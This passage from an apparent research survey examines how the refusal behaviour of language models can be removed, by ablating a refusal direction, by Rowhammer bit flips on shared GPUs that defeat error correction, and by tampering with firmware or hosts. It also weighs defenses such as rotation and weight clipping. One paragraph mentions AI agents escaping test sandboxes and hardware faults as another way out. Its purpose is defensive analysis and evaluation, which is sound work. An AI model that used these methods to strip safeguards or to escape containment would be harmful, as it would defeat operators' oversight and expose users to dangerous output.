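The evidence on the refusal direction comes from one model and the map of clusters from another, so the evidence may not apply to all ten models. It also covers only one direction, whereas Wollschläger and colleagues found several that control refusal, and the flips could have suppressed one of the others.

The direction may also partly represent harm rather than refusal. Chua and colleagues found that the harm and refusal directions diverge most in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B. If Coalson and colleagues were mostly measuring harm, the flips could have suppressed refusal without the measurement showing it.

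Both analyses are correlational because they record activations without changing them. The map is the weaker of the two because its separate clusters show only that the corrupted model still processes the two groups of requests differently, which a difference in subject matter alone could explain.

### From a readable site to a controlling one

The guess that an attack should hit the refusal direction rests on two inferences, either of which can be wrong. The first is that if researchers can read harm or refusal from a site, that site must control whether the model refuses. The second is that if a site controls refusal, it must be the easiest place to change it.

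In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) tested how much a probe's accuracy proves, using political censorship as the main example. A probe is a simple linear classifier, here trained on a model's activations. Frank gave nine open models 24 questions on subjects that are politically sensitive in China and 24 matched questions on other subjects, then trained probes to tell the two sets apart. The probes scored 100% at every layer tested in every model. But such probes also scored 100% at separating questions about food from questions about technology. In Qwen3-8B, they scored 100% at nearly every layer even when Frank shuffled the labels at random.

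The perfect scores are explained by the fact that a linear classifier in d dimensions can usually fit any labeling of up to d + 1 points. In a plane, for example, a straight line can separate any labeling of three points, as long as the points don't all lie on one line. Frank had 48 prompts and, in Qwen3-8B, 4,096 dimensions, so a perfect fit was almost guaranteed.

It is more informative to test the probe on a subject it hasn't seen. When Frank trained it on five political subjects and tested it on a sixth, average accuracy was 94% to 100% at the best layer of each of eight models. In a similar test, probes trained on shuffled labels were about 50% accurate. The models evidently have a general representation of political sensitivity, although some of the held-out subjects had only two prompts.

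The probe could read the concept, but that didn't show that the model acted on it, so Frank removed a direction from four models. This direction was the difference between average activations, as in the refusal work, not the one the probe had learned. In three models, the censorship disappeared and the answers became accurate. The fourth often substituted the wrong historical events, apparently because its factual knowledge was entangled with the same direction.

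In other cases, the sites where a concept can be read are mostly not the sites that control the output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) sampled thousands of sparse-autoencoder features from two Gemma 2 models, linked each feature to a short list of words, and gave each feature two scores. The input score is the share of the feature's top-activating tokens that appear on its list. The output score measures how much boosting the feature raises the probability of a word on the list.

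Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. One feature responded reliably to the word "primary", with an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Boosting it had no useful effect until the output broke down into repetitions of "school". Another had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and boosting it made the model write a coherent sentence about a girl's hair. High input scores were concentrated in the early layers and high output scores in the last third. Discarding features with low output scores made steering work two to three times as well.

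But both scores depend on single words, so a feature that changes the model's decision without favoring particular words would score low on both. Most features in the middle layers did score low on both, and activations for harmful and harmless requests begin to separate in those layers, so the study provides little evidence about refusal itself. The closest evidence for directions is in *Centered Ablation*, where Dang and Ngo (2026) report that the most discriminative direction they tested was the least effective one to remove.

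### From a controlling site to the best place to intervene

Even a site with a proven causal role may be a poor guide to where a change will work best. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, showed this for facts stored in GPT-J, an older model with six billion weights. They used a method called causal tracing to find where the model held each fact. For example, GPT-J completed a sentence about the city where the Space Needle stands with "Seattle" at a probability of 0.923. Adding noise to the name of the building cut this to 0.001. The researchers then restored the original activations in a few layers at a time and measured how much of the lost probability came back:

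tracing effect = (p restored − p noised) / (p intact − p noised).

If restoring one site brings the probability back to 0.462, its tracing effect is 0.461/0.922 = 0.5.

They next edited the weights to replace each of 652 facts with a false one, trying several layers for each fact. Larger tracing effects generally did not predict more successful edits. In most layers the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was close to zero, and in the layer normally used for editing it was −0.13. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

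These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because edits achieved over 96% of the possible change on average in every layer except the last, leaving little variation for tracing to explain. But the high success rate supports the same conclusion, since it shows that an editor could overwrite a fact in almost any layer. The result also held for other editing methods, models and datasets. In a variant of the task that matched the conditions of tracing more closely, tracing predicted success somewhat, but the choice of layer still mattered much more.

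In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) found the same problem with truthfulness, a behavior closer to safety. In a model with seven billion weights and 1,024 attention heads, they chose the 16 heads from which a probe could best tell true answers from false ones. Simple steering worked much better at these heads than at 16 random ones, which suggested that truthfulness was located there. When they used training to find the best edit for each set of heads, the chosen heads did about as well as fine-tuning the whole model, but random heads often did just as well.

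Editing a single head matched the result of full fine-tuning for five of 24 heads picked at random, and none of those five had high probe accuracy. If the sample is representative, roughly 70 to 430 of the model's heads would work when edited alone. A sufficiently optimized edit can apparently create the behavior at many sites, including some that had little to do with it before.

This warning also applies in reverse to bit flips. Coalson and colleagues found their bits by optimization, so the bits show where someone can force a model to answer harmful requests. A defender would be wrong to infer from them where the intact model computes whether to refuse.

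The researchers in these studies may have misidentified the true site. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) removed that uncertainty in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* by choosing the site themselves. They taught two models facts about fictional authors. For a tenth of the facts, they let training change only a random tenth of the MLPs' output weight vectors. They then tried to make the models forget that tenth of the facts by changing either the same vectors or an equal number of others.

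Knowing the true site didn't measurably help. Lee and colleagues made 16 comparisons of the two choices, covering four unlearning methods, two models and two measures of how well a model forgot the target facts while keeping the rest. No difference was statistically significant, and the smallest p-value was 0.31. With five runs for each comparison, the tests could have missed a small benefit but should have detected a large one.

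### Evidence that the right site helps

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) got a more favorable result in a similar experiment. They trained models to memorize the personal details of invented people and confined each group's details to a random 5% of most of the model's weights. In the smaller model, the best ordinary unlearning method suppressed email addresses almost as well as a method that was given their location. But its changes were nearly unrelated to where the addresses were stored, scoring 0.515 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The method that was given the location scored 0.915.

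The methods differed when Boglioni and colleagues tried to recover the forgotten addresses. They briefly trained the altered models on other personal details, then asked for the forgotten ones up to 200 times. Models altered with the informed method leaked the fewest email addresses. For numerical details such as phone numbers, the best ordinary method resisted recovery equally well. The informed method also used a different training objective, so information about the site may not explain its whole advantage.

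The two studies can both be right, because Lee and colleagues measured how well a model forgot at the time, while Boglioni and colleagues also measured whether the forgetting lasted. An edit in the wrong place may block access to information without removing it. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2025) also argue that the choice of site matters, and that researchers can choose better by working out the mechanism that retrieves a fact.

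Durability matters much less to an attacker who corrupts memory, because the corruption only has to last until the operator reloads the model, and nobody will retrain the model before then. A defender who wants to remove dangerous knowledge from an open model needs the change to last, because anyone with a copy can try to train the knowledge back in. Finding the right site could therefore be very useful to the defender but of little use to the attacker.

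### A small cause in the refusal circuit

Most of this evidence concerns facts and truthfulness, and refusal could be different. *How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) traced how three models go from detecting a topic to refusing. In each model, an attention head partway through the network helped start the refusal signal, and later heads strengthened it.

A search for the largest direct contributors to refusal would have missed the starting head. In Qwen3-8B, it supplied less than 1% of the direct push toward refusal and ranked 292nd among 1,152 heads on that measure. But removing it weakened the contributions of five of the six later heads that Frank tested.

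The head was also a poor target. When Frank removed the corresponding head from Phi-4-mini, the model still refused all 30 test prompts. Removing 26 heads together left 18 refusals out of 30. In Gemma 2, a similar group intervention left 29 refusals. These were small tests with automated grading, and 30 refusals out of 30 is compatible with a true loss of up to about 10%. Still, they show that a site can have a measurable causal role and be nearly useless to an attacker. Refusal probably survives the removal because the MLPs and many later heads also carry the signal.

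### Sites that do coincide

Nevertheless, the case for overlap is strong in one respect, which is that an attacker could target the sites researchers have found. Removing the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found by reading activations largely disabled refusal, and so did pruning the weights that Wei and colleagues ranked as important for safety.

Coalson and colleagues compared flipping bits with removing the refusal direction. Removing the direction worked about as well on most of their models, and it did slightly less damage to accuracy. These two attacks produced more similar replies than any other pair they compared, with similar step-by-step content, although the activations behind the replies differed.

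Which site is easier to attack depends on how the attacker can change the weights. Removing a direction takes a few hundred prompts and one short calculation, while finding the bits to flip took days of computing for a single model. Someone with a copy of an open model can change many weights as easily as a few, so the site identified by interpretability research is the easier target. An attacker who has to force changes through faulty memory must work for every bit, and removing the direction would take tens of millions to billions of times as many changes as flipping the selected bits, which makes it infeasible.

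The last step of the argument, that the site controlling a behavior is also the easiest to attack, is therefore roughly right when an attacker has an open model's weights but wrong for attacks on memory. Defenders who protect a hosted model against memory faults can't assume that guarding the refusal direction, or the weights that contribute most to it, will cover the bits an attacker would gain most from flipping.

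### How to measure the overlap directly

Coalson and colleagues compared the corrupted sites with those interpretability finds by looking at activations and replies, which give only indirect evidence about the weights. A researcher could test the overlap directly by counting how many of the weights Coalson and colleagues flipped are also among those Wei and colleagues ranked as most important for safety, since both groups studied the chat version of Llama-2 7B.

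Suppose the safety list contains 1% of all weights. Among 25 weights chosen at random, an average of 0.25 would be on the list, and the chance of three or more is about 0.2%. Three matches among the 25 weights flipped in an attack would therefore be far more than chance predicts. That overlap would interest someone studying how refusal works, but a defense that protected only the listed weights would not stop the other 22 flips.

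Random weights are also too easy a comparison, because an attacker's search favors weights with a large effect on the output, and those may rank highly for any task. A fairer control would be the bits that do the most damage to ordinary abilities. *SBFA* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2025) found these clustered in certain layers and parameter types, and found others elsewhere when the search excluded the main cluster. The safety list would also have to be stable. Li, Su and colleagues showed that such lists change with the dataset, so a low overlap might only mean that the researcher used the wrong prompts.

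A more useful measurement for defenders would be how many extra bit flips an attacker needs to avoid the safety weights that interpretability identifies. A researcher could run the same search for bits twice, once on the whole model and once with those weights excluded, and compare the number of flips needed for the same success rate. If the number rose from 25 to 30, protecting the safety weights would achieve very little. If it rose to several thousand, they would be worth protecting even if few of the original flips had landed on them.

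## Hardware demonstrations and the access they require

In simulation, an attacker can flip any bit in the model, but on the graphics cards (GPUs) that run most language models, only a small share of bits can flip at all, and error correction repairs many of the flips that do occur. The attacker must also be able to run a program on the right machine or have physical access to it. Researchers have tested these obstacles on real GPUs since 2025, and their results are more worrying for the security of shared computers in general than for refusal.

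### How Rowhammer flips a bit

Memory chips store each bit as electric charge in a cell, and the cells sit in tightly packed rows. The charge leaks, so the hardware rewrites every row many times a second. Reading a row also slightly disturbs the charge in nearby rows. This is normally harmless because the next rewrite restores the charge. But if a program reads the same row often enough before the next rewrite, a nearby cell can lose enough charge to change its value. The program never writes to the row that changes, so the rules that keep one program out of another's memory don't prevent the change.

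An attacker can flip only certain bits this way, because some memory cells are weaker than others. The weak cells differ from card to card, so the attacker has to find them by trial. Most modern memory chips also track heavily used rows and rewrite their neighbors early. Researchers have repeatedly got around this protection, first in the memory used by CPUs, where Rowhammer has been known for over a decade, and more recently on GPUs.

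### What error correction can and can't repair

Suppose a memory stored every bit four times, so that a 0 became 0000. If one copy flips, the memory holds 0100, and the hardware can restore the 0 by majority vote. If two copies flip, it holds 0110, and the hardware can detect the error but can't determine whether the original was 0 or 1. If three copies flip, it holds 0111, which looks the same as a 1 with one flipped copy. The hardware then changes it to 1111 and returns the wrong value without warning.

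Error-correcting memory (ECC) on GPUs has the same three outcomes but uses much less extra storage. It repairs one flipped bit in a block of data and detects two, but three may cause an undetected error. Coalson and colleagues say that ECC uses up to 6% of the memory and causes a slowdown of up to 10%, and that operators often leave it off.

### From eight flips to tens of thousands

In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) reported the first Rowhammer attack on a discrete graphics card. They produced up to eight bit flips across four banks (sections) of memory in an Nvidia RTX A6000, a workstation card, and used such flips to cut the accuracy of image classifiers by up to 80%. They didn't test language models or refusal, and ruining a classifier's accuracy is much easier than removing one behavior from a model while leaving the rest intact.

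Eight flips in four banks is about 16 per gigabyte. Three more attacks followed in 2026, and the best reached 758 flips per gigabyte on the same model of card. ECC stopped all of them, because flips this sparse almost never land in the same block.

In August 2026 the Toronto group published a much stronger attack in *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026). It caused 114,488 bit flips per gigabyte on the A6000 with ECC off, about 7,000 times as many as the year before. On the A5000, another workstation card, it caused 377,552 per gigabyte, not far below the 550,000 that the strongest attacks have reached in CPU memory.

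The number of flips matters so much because ECC fails only when several flips hit one block. If n flips land at random among W blocks, the expected number of blocks with two flips is about

n² / 2W,

so ten times as many flips produce a hundred times as many double errors. The four tested banks of the A5000 contain about 16.8 million blocks of 16 bytes, the size that Lin and colleagues assume for error correction. The attack produced about 94,000 flips there, for which the formula predicts 94,000² / 33.6 million, or roughly 263 double errors. The researchers found 306. They also found two triple errors, where chance predicts about half of one. With only eight flips, as in *GPUHammer*, the chance of even one double error would have been about one in a million. The attack therefore overwhelmed ECC mostly by sheer numbers.

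These counts come from cards with ECC off, so they show which errors ECC would have had to handle. The researchers could test the attack with ECC on only for the A6000, because they had rented the other three cards from a cloud provider that did not let customers turn it on. On the A6000, a double error stopped every program on the card about once an hour. Each stop required a reset, which can take up to 20 minutes in a cloud system, so an attacker could keep the card out of service for more than five hours a day in total.

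Lin and colleagues also used uncorrected errors to turn an ordinary program into one with full control of the host computer. This took about four days of preparation on the A6000, and the attacker's program had sole use of the card. The paper demonstrates this takeover only on the A6000, although The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reported it on all four cards with ECC on. Kaspersky's *GPUThor* (2026), a blog post by the security company, understates the result by describing the attack as able to bypass ECC "in theory", when Lin and colleagues did it on a real card.

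### Which cards were vulnerable

The attack worked on four workstation cards of one generation and failed on everything else the team tried.

| Card | Memory | Flips per gigabyte, ECC off | Result with ECC on |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A6000 | GDDR6 | 114,488 | Crashes and takeover of the host |
| RTX A5000 | GDDR6 | 377,552 | Not tested |
| RTX A4500 | GDDR6 | 75,024 | Not tested |
| RTX A4000 | GDDR6 | 72,768 | Not tested |
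| RTX 3080 Mobile, A10 | GDDR6 | None | Not tested |
| RTX Ada workstation cards, L4, L40 | GDDR6 | None | Not tested |
| RTX 4090 | GDDR6X | None | Not tested |
| A30 | High-bandwidth memory (HBM2) | None | Not tested |

The type of memory can't be the whole explanation. The A10 is a data-center card with GDDR6 memory and a chip from the same family as the four vulnerable cards, but it showed no flips. Lin and colleagues suspect that cards differ in their built-in protection, in which case a more sophisticated attack might work on some of the resistant cards. They tested one gigabyte on each resistant card, so the negative results are also based on small samples. Large samples are hard to get on GPUs because the memory is soldered to the card, according to the GPUHammer website.

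High-bandwidth memory matters most for large hosted models. According to *GPUHammer*, Nvidia uses it only in server cards, including the A100, a common data-center card. The Next Web cited a report that the takeover could still work on A100 servers, but the paper's claim is narrower. The A100 can confine an error to the program that triggered it, which limits crashes, but its ECC can repair only one flipped bit per block. The researchers infer that silent triple errors would still allow a takeover. An attacker would first have to cause such errors on an A100, and the researchers report no flips on one. They don't list the A100 among the cards they tested, and the team's 2025 attack produced no flips on it.

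This is fairly good evidence that the published attacks don't work on the A100, but it doesn't show that high-bandwidth memory is immune. Lin and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Olgun and colleagues on Rowhammer in HBM2 chips, and expect the error correction built into newer memory chips to remain vulnerable to multiple bit flips.

### How Nvidia's advice changed

In its first notice, in July 2025, Nvidia told customers to turn on system-level ECC and said that the risk "varies based on DRAM device, platform, design specification, and system settings", as quoted by The Hacker News (2025). The advice covered most of its recent workstation and data-center products. It was sound at the time, since ECC stopped every GPU attack then known.

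Lin and colleagues told Nvidia about the stronger attack in April 2026, and the company issued a second notice on August 21. OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing capacity among researchers, summarized the notice for its members. A driver update can't fully fix the problem. Nvidia still recommends ECC but no longer treats it as sufficient. It advises operators to combine ECC with hardware isolation that limits which parts of the host's memory a graphics card can reach, to monitor memory errors, and to review who shares each card. It also recommends data-center products where security matters most.

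The isolation blocks some routes from the card to the host, but Lin and colleagues report that a takeover based on a silent triple error can succeed even with isolation on. They found only one such error on the A6000 with ECC enabled, so the takeover depends on a rare event.

### Removing refusal on a shared card

None of these GPU studies tried to make a language model answer harmful requests. Coalson and colleagues, a team that included all three people who wrote *GPUHammer*, did so on an A6000 before the stronger attack was available. They flipped bits in the GPU memory holding five open models, which then answered 69% to 91% of harmful test requests, compared with 80% to 98% in their simulations.

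The hardware attack worked with only two weak memory cells, which is impressive because at 16 flips per gigabyte, only about one bit in 500 million on the card can flip. A list of ideal bits from a simulation is almost useless at that rate, because there is little chance that even one of them will sit in a weak cell.

It also depended on several conditions:

- The attacker and the operator of the model shared one graphics card, taking turns to compute while both kept data in its memory.
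- The attacker could run programs on the card with ordinary user rights, and could influence where in memory the targeted weights ended up.
- The system used a particular kind of memory management, and moved idle jobs out of the card's memory and back again.
- ECC was off.
- The attacker knew the model's architecture and weights.

Some of these conditions are common. Nvidia supports sharing cards in this way, and many services run open models whose weights anyone can download. The later Toronto study also gives some support to the assumption about ECC, because the provider of three rented cards didn't let customers turn ECC on. But that evidence covers only one provider and workstation cards.

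Coalson and colleagues say that the attacker doesn't strictly need the exact weights, but in their simulations bit flips carried over well only between closely related models. An operator who lightly fine-tunes a public model could therefore still be exposed, but an attacker couldn't use a public model to plan an attack on an unrelated private one.

Model size is another practical limit. At 16 bits per weight, an 8-billion-weight model takes 16 gigabytes and fits on an A6000, which has 48. A 70-billion-weight model takes 140 gigabytes, so it has to be compressed or spread over several such cards. Operators of the largest models probably fill whole servers with them, which leaves less room for another user's program on the same card.

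### Whether defeating ECC makes this attack easier

Since August 2026, attackers have been able to flip far more bits on the four vulnerable cards. With ECC off, about one bit in 75,000 can flip on an A6000, compared with one in 500 million a year earlier. Attackers who had only two weak cells to use against refusal could now choose among thousands, so the 69% to 91% range may underestimate what is possible on such a card today, though nobody has published a test of this.

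With ECC on, an attacker gains much less. ECC repairs single flips before they reach the model. Double errors stop every program on the card, including the model, and the operator then has to load fresh weights. The crash is useful to a saboteur, but the reload restores the model's refusals. An attacker who wants the model to keep running without refusals needs silent triple errors in weights that matter for refusal. Lin and colleagues found two triple errors among about 189,000 flips on their four cards. Removing refusals through a hardware attack with ECC enabled therefore looks much harder than the headline about defeating ECC suggests.

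An attacker who takes over the host no longer needs to flip weights one by one.

### Tampering through the rest of the machine

A server depends on much hardware and software besides its graphics memory. In October 2026 the security company Eclypsium published a report on how an attacker could use these other parts against an AI model. *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026), the company's own account, describes a demonstration of how compromised infrastructure could affect a model and its reasoning without ordinary security tools detecting it.

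The report describes several layers that control a running model, including firmware (the low-level software built into hardware), memory controllers and management processors. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) explains that an attacker who compromises any of them might be able to change the model's weights. The easiest target is the host machine that runs the model. One risk in the report is a small change that makes a coding model more likely to suggest insecure software.

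This scenario endangers ordinary users more than the loss of refusals does. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe or spreadsheet help gets much the same answer whether or not the model would refuse to help with a crime. But someone who asks for code could be harmed if the model has become more likely to choose an unsafe option, even without learning anything new.

Garland says that Nvidia partnered with Eclypsium on the demonstration, so it can't be read as an outside accusation that Nvidia disputes. But both companies have a commercial interest. Eclypsium sells products that protect firmware and hardware, including AI servers, and Nvidia sells the servers' main components. Their interests are a reason to be careful with claims about how urgent the problem is, though not to doubt that the tampering works.

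The attack is less direct than headlines made it sound, because the attacker must first control the machine. Lyngaas (2026), in *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*, reported for CNN that the hardware behind major models can be hacked, and International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026) mentioned bypassed safeguards and misinformation. Neither outcome is surprising once an attacker controls the machine. The demonstration provides little evidence of how often attackers gain that control, which depends on the ordinary security of the data center.

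Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *FATCAT*, used physical access to two embedded computer boards to induce faults that made small models with about one billion weights answer requests they normally refuse.

### Who would need a hardware fault

The attackers in these studies differ in what they can reach, and most of them have an easier way to get what they want.

| Attacker | Access | Knowledge needed | Cost of using hardware faults | Easier alternative |
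|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who downloads open weights | A full copy of the model | Already complete | Pointless | Edit or retrain the copy |
| Co-tenant on a shared card | Programs on the same card as the model | The model's weights, or those of a close relative | Days of computing and a vulnerable card | A private copy, if the weights are public |
| Insider or intruder who controls the server | Model files, memory, instructions and filters | Little beyond how the system is set up | Pointless | Replace the model or switch off its filters |
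| Thief or device owner | The circuit board | The weights, or much trial and error | Specialist equipment and repeated attempts | Replace the model if the device isn't locked |
| User with only a chat window | Prompts and replies | None | No demonstrated method | Jailbreak prompts |

People who download open weights don't need to exploit memory faults because they can already write to every weight. Removing a refusal direction or fine-tuning the model on a few examples takes far less effort than hammering memory, and the change lasts. Horvath and colleagues concede this about their own attack. They argue that the attack matters when the model is tied to a device, either because its weights are secret and never leave the device, or because the model controls what the device does, as in a robot.

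The co-tenant is the only attacker in the table for whom Rowhammer is the natural tool, but this attacker's motive is hard to explain. The attacker needs the weights to find useful bits to flip, a search that Coalson and colleagues estimate takes about nine days on one data-center GPU for a model with seven billion weights. Anyone who has the weights can also remove the model's refusals and get the same harmful answers by running it privately, without attacking another computer. Attacking the hosted copy makes sense only if the attacker has a goal that requires that copy, such as embarrassing the operator, letting other people misuse the service, or reaching private tools and data that the hosted model can use.

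An attacker would have a much clearer motive to target a proprietary model that is more capable than any open one, because they would have no private copy to use instead. But they would also have no weights to search for sensitive targets. Horvath and colleagues note that the attacker would have to find these targets by trial on the device, and they don't test whether this works. Proprietary models are also more likely to run on data-center cards, where the published Rowhammer attacks have mostly failed.

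The Next Web points out that a card with only one user is still exposed if it runs untrusted code, such as a downloaded software package or an AI agent in a sandbox (a restricted environment meant to contain it). The article mentions two cases from the summer of 2026 in which AI agents escaped their test environments. Neither escape needed a hardware flaw, which fits the pattern in the table, but a reliable Rowhammer attack would give such an agent another way out.

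An insider with full control of a server has the least reason to flip bits. They can load a different model, rewrite its system prompt, disable the filter on its replies or change the answers before they reach the user. An outsider who takes over the host through Rowhammer is in the same position. With this much control, flipping selected bits would mainly help to hide the change, since a flip in working memory leaves the model file untouched.

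A thief, or an owner who wants to get around a device's restrictions, may find the device locked. Horvath and colleagues assume one that checks its software at startup and protects the stored weights. Without those protections, they say, an attacker could just replace the model or log in and edit it. Their tests of refusal used laboratory equipment. A setup costing under $1,000 also caused faults in one of the boards, so money is a smaller obstacle than physical access and the skill to use the equipment.

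Users with only chat access can't hammer memory, and accidental faults are too rare and unpredictable to rely on. These users are by far the largest group, and prompts remain their practical way to attack a model.

### Whether anyone has done this outside a laboratory

There is no publicly known case of an attacker using a hardware fault to weaken a deployed model's refusals. Every result above comes from researchers working on their own machines or rented cloud machines. TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* reported in 2025 that nobody was actively exploiting the flaw in GPU memory.

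The lack of known cases is only moderate evidence that none have occurred. Reloading the model restores a flipped weight to its original value, and an operator who notices a few strange answers would probably blame the prompt or the model before suspecting the memory. But a simpler explanation is that attackers have easier options. They can get harmful answers from open models or with jailbreak prompts, and those who break into a server can do more valuable things there than remove refusals.

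### Why study unlikely attackers

One reason is that an attack can become practical quickly. In July 2025, turning on ECC stopped every known Rowhammer attack on GPUs. Thirteen months later it no longer did, because attacks could produce about 7,000 times as many bit flips on the same model of card. The Toronto group planned to release its code in November 2026, which would reduce the skill needed to repeat the work. An operator who plans only for attacks that are practical today may have to replace hardware once attacks improve, which is expensive when the memory is soldered to the card.

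Operators can also use this research to learn which conditions an attack depends on, some of which are easy to remove. Coalson and colleagues needed a shared card with ECC off. An operator can defeat the attack as they carried it out by giving the model its own card or turning ECC on, without knowing which weights matter for refusal.

A third reason, unrelated to hardware attackers, is that evaluators can tamper with a model themselves to learn more about it than prompts reveal. Che and colleagues make this case in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025). Their starting point is that ordinary safety tests, which use prompts, can show that a model sometimes gives harmful answers but can't rule out that an untested prompt would get one.

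Suppose a model refuses all 500 prompts in a test. If future prompts come from the same source, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than

1 − 0.05^(1/500) ≈ 0.6%

of them will succeed. But attackers don't draw prompts at random. They keep looking until they find one that works, and the 0.6% figure says nothing about what a determined search would find.

Tampering with a model's activations or weights lets testers search for failures more thoroughly than prompting does. A prompt can affect the model's answer only by changing its activations, and direct edits can produce many changes that no known prompt would. If the model still doesn't give harmful help after such edits, this is stronger evidence that the ability is missing or well protected than refusals to prompts alone. When a tiny edit is enough to produce harmful help, the model probably already had the ability, and a future jailbreak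 may elicit it.

Che and colleagues tested this idea on models that developers had trained to lose dangerous knowledge. They compared five kinds of input attack with six kinds of tampering. The success of tampering predicted the success of input attacks left out of the comparison, though it tended to overestimate it. They also found that 16 or fewer steps of fine-tuning could undo the effects of leading methods for removing knowledge. Testing those models with prompts alone could have made them look much safer than they were.

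The method is more limited for testing refusal than for testing knowledge. Simulations by Coalson and colleagues suggest that nearly any open chat model will lose its refusals if a tester can choose 25 bits to flip, so that test does little to show which models are safer. It would be more useful to measure how large a change each model can withstand, such as the number of flips or fine-tuning steps before it answers a set share of harmful requests. Testers would also have to check that the altered model still works, and that the tampering revealed an existing ability instead of creating one. The last check matters because, in Wang and Veitch's experiments on truthfulness, a sufficiently optimized edit could produce the behavior even at randomly chosen sites.

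The right test also depends on how the developer will release the model. Tampering is a realistic threat to an open model, because anyone who downloads the weights can do it. For a hosted model, tampering is a stress test that goes beyond what almost any user could do, and a poor result means the developer shouldn't rely on refusal alone. Evaluators can run either test in software on a copy of the model, without faulty memory, if the developer gives them access to the weights.

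## Defenses that make the model itself less fragile

Developers who can't rule out faults or tampering can try to build a model that keeps refusing when some of its weights or activations change. Published defenses limit how far one bad weight can shift an output, keep weights within a fixed range, spread refusal over more of the network, or steer activations toward refusal while the model runs. Several work well against the change they were designed for, but few have been tested against an adaptive attacker, who knows the defense and plans around it. Tests of the most thoroughly studied defense against bit flips did not measure refusal.

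### Rotation

Liu and Chen's defense, Rotated Robustness, targets outlier channels, the few channels whose activations are large enough to turn a small weight error into a large output error. It spreads each outlier over many channels before the activations reach the weights.

The method relies on an orthogonal matrix Q, which rotates or reflects a vector without changing its length. Its transpose Qᵀ (the same matrix with rows and columns swapped) undoes the rotation, so QQᵀ is the identity matrix, which changes nothing. It can therefore go between a layer's activations X and weights W without affecting the output:

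Y = XW = X(QQᵀ)W = (XQ)(QᵀW).

The developer computes QᵀW once and stores it in place of W. While the model runs, each protected layer multiplies its incoming activations by Q and then by the stored weights.

Suppose a layer has two input channels with activations (6, 0.2) and weights (0.1, 0.5). The output is 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7. One suitable Q turns any pair (a, b) into

( (a + b)/√2, (a − b)/√2 ).

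Rotation changes the activations to (4.38, 4.10) and the weights to (0.42, −0.28), but the output is still 0.7, apart from rounding. Without rotation, a fault that adds 1 to one stored weight changes the output by 6 if it hits the first weight and by 0.2 if it hits the second. With rotation, the same fault changes the output by about 4.4 or 4.1, so rotation reduces the largest error but increases the smallest.

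Two channels reduce the worst case only by a factor of √2, so the method repeats the mixing in rounds. Each round doubles the number of channels that share an outlier. After k rounds, an activation x contributes

|x| / 2^(k/2)

to each of 2ᵏ channels. Nine rounds turn the outlier of about 6 that Liu and Chen traced in OPT-125M into 6/√512 ≈ 0.27 in each of 512 channels, not much above the 0.2 of its ordinary neighbors. Contributions from several channels can still add up in one place, so the formula doesn't cap the total.

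Channels with the largest outliers get the most rounds of mixing and the others get fewer, which saves time. When Liu and Chen assigned the same amount of mixing to channels at random, 100 chosen bit flips raised the perplexity of Llama-2-7B to about 181,000. With the assignment based on outliers, it stayed at 5.3.

Rotation adds modest overhead. On an Nvidia H200, a data-center card, it increased storage for the protected weights by 0.1% to 0.6% in four models. Reading a prompt took 5% to 14% longer, and generating each token took 0.5% to 10% longer. The developer also has to round the rotated weights to 8 bits, so the output no longer exactly matches the original model's.

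With rotation, no model collapsed in the random-fault trials. This is a clear improvement for Qwen2.5-7B, which had collapsed most often without it. The result is weaker evidence of improvement for the two models that had collapsed only once, because a model with a true failure rate of 0.1% gets through 1,000 trials without a collapse about 37% of the time.

To test chosen flips, Liu and Chen searched each protected model afresh for its most damaging bits, using the rotated weights that an attacker would find in memory. Undefended models had passed the failure threshold after 2 to 18 flips. With rotation, OPT-125M passed it after 79 flips and Qwen2.5-0.5B after 99, while the other six models were still below it after 100. Models protected by Forget and Rewire, an earlier defense that redistributes the work of important connections, all failed within 46 flips. They also took 2.5 to 8.6 times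 as long to process prompts, though Liu and Chen had to write their own version of the defense for this hardware.

Much of the protection seems to come from rotation in general. QuaRot, an existing rotation designed for compressing models, did equally well on five of the eight models and failed after 40, 43 and 80 flips on the other three. Operators who compress models this way may already have some protection.

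Liu and Chen also considered an attacker who knows every detail of the rotation. They took three single-bit faults that wreck undefended models and counted how many stored bits an attacker would have to change to recreate the same error in the rotated weights. The counts were 1,906 for OPT-125M, 6,133 for Qwen2.5-7B and 12,197 for Llama-2-7B. An attacker doesn't need to recreate that particular error, so these counts greatly overstate the strength of the defense. The earlier search, which used no knowledge of the rotation, pushed the protected OPT-125M past the failure threshold with 79 flips. Liu and Chen say that the counts are not a lower bound on the number of flips an attack needs.

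All of these tests measured perplexity or general ability. After 100 chosen flips, the protected Qwen2.5-7B still scored 71.5% on a selection of knowledge questions, but attacks on refusal are designed not to change such scores. Rotation may make those attacks harder if they also depend on outlier channels, and a test on harmful requests would be easy to add. Rotation can't stop someone who can alter the activations from removing the refusal direction, because each layer produces the same output as before, apart from rounding, and the direction is still in the residual stream.

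### Limits on weights and activations

The team that removed refusal from ten open models with 5 to 25 bit flips measured refusal under four defenses, testing each on three models. They first used flips chosen for the undefended model. For three of the defenses, they also tested flips chosen by an attacker who knew about the defense. The table gives the average share of harmful requests that the models answered.

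| Defense | What it does | No defense | Attacker unaware of it | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranger | Holds activations within the range seen on ordinary text | 87.2% | 87.2% | Not tested |
| Weight clipping | Moves any weight outside its layer's original range back to the nearest limit | 87.2% | 9.6% | 70.2% |
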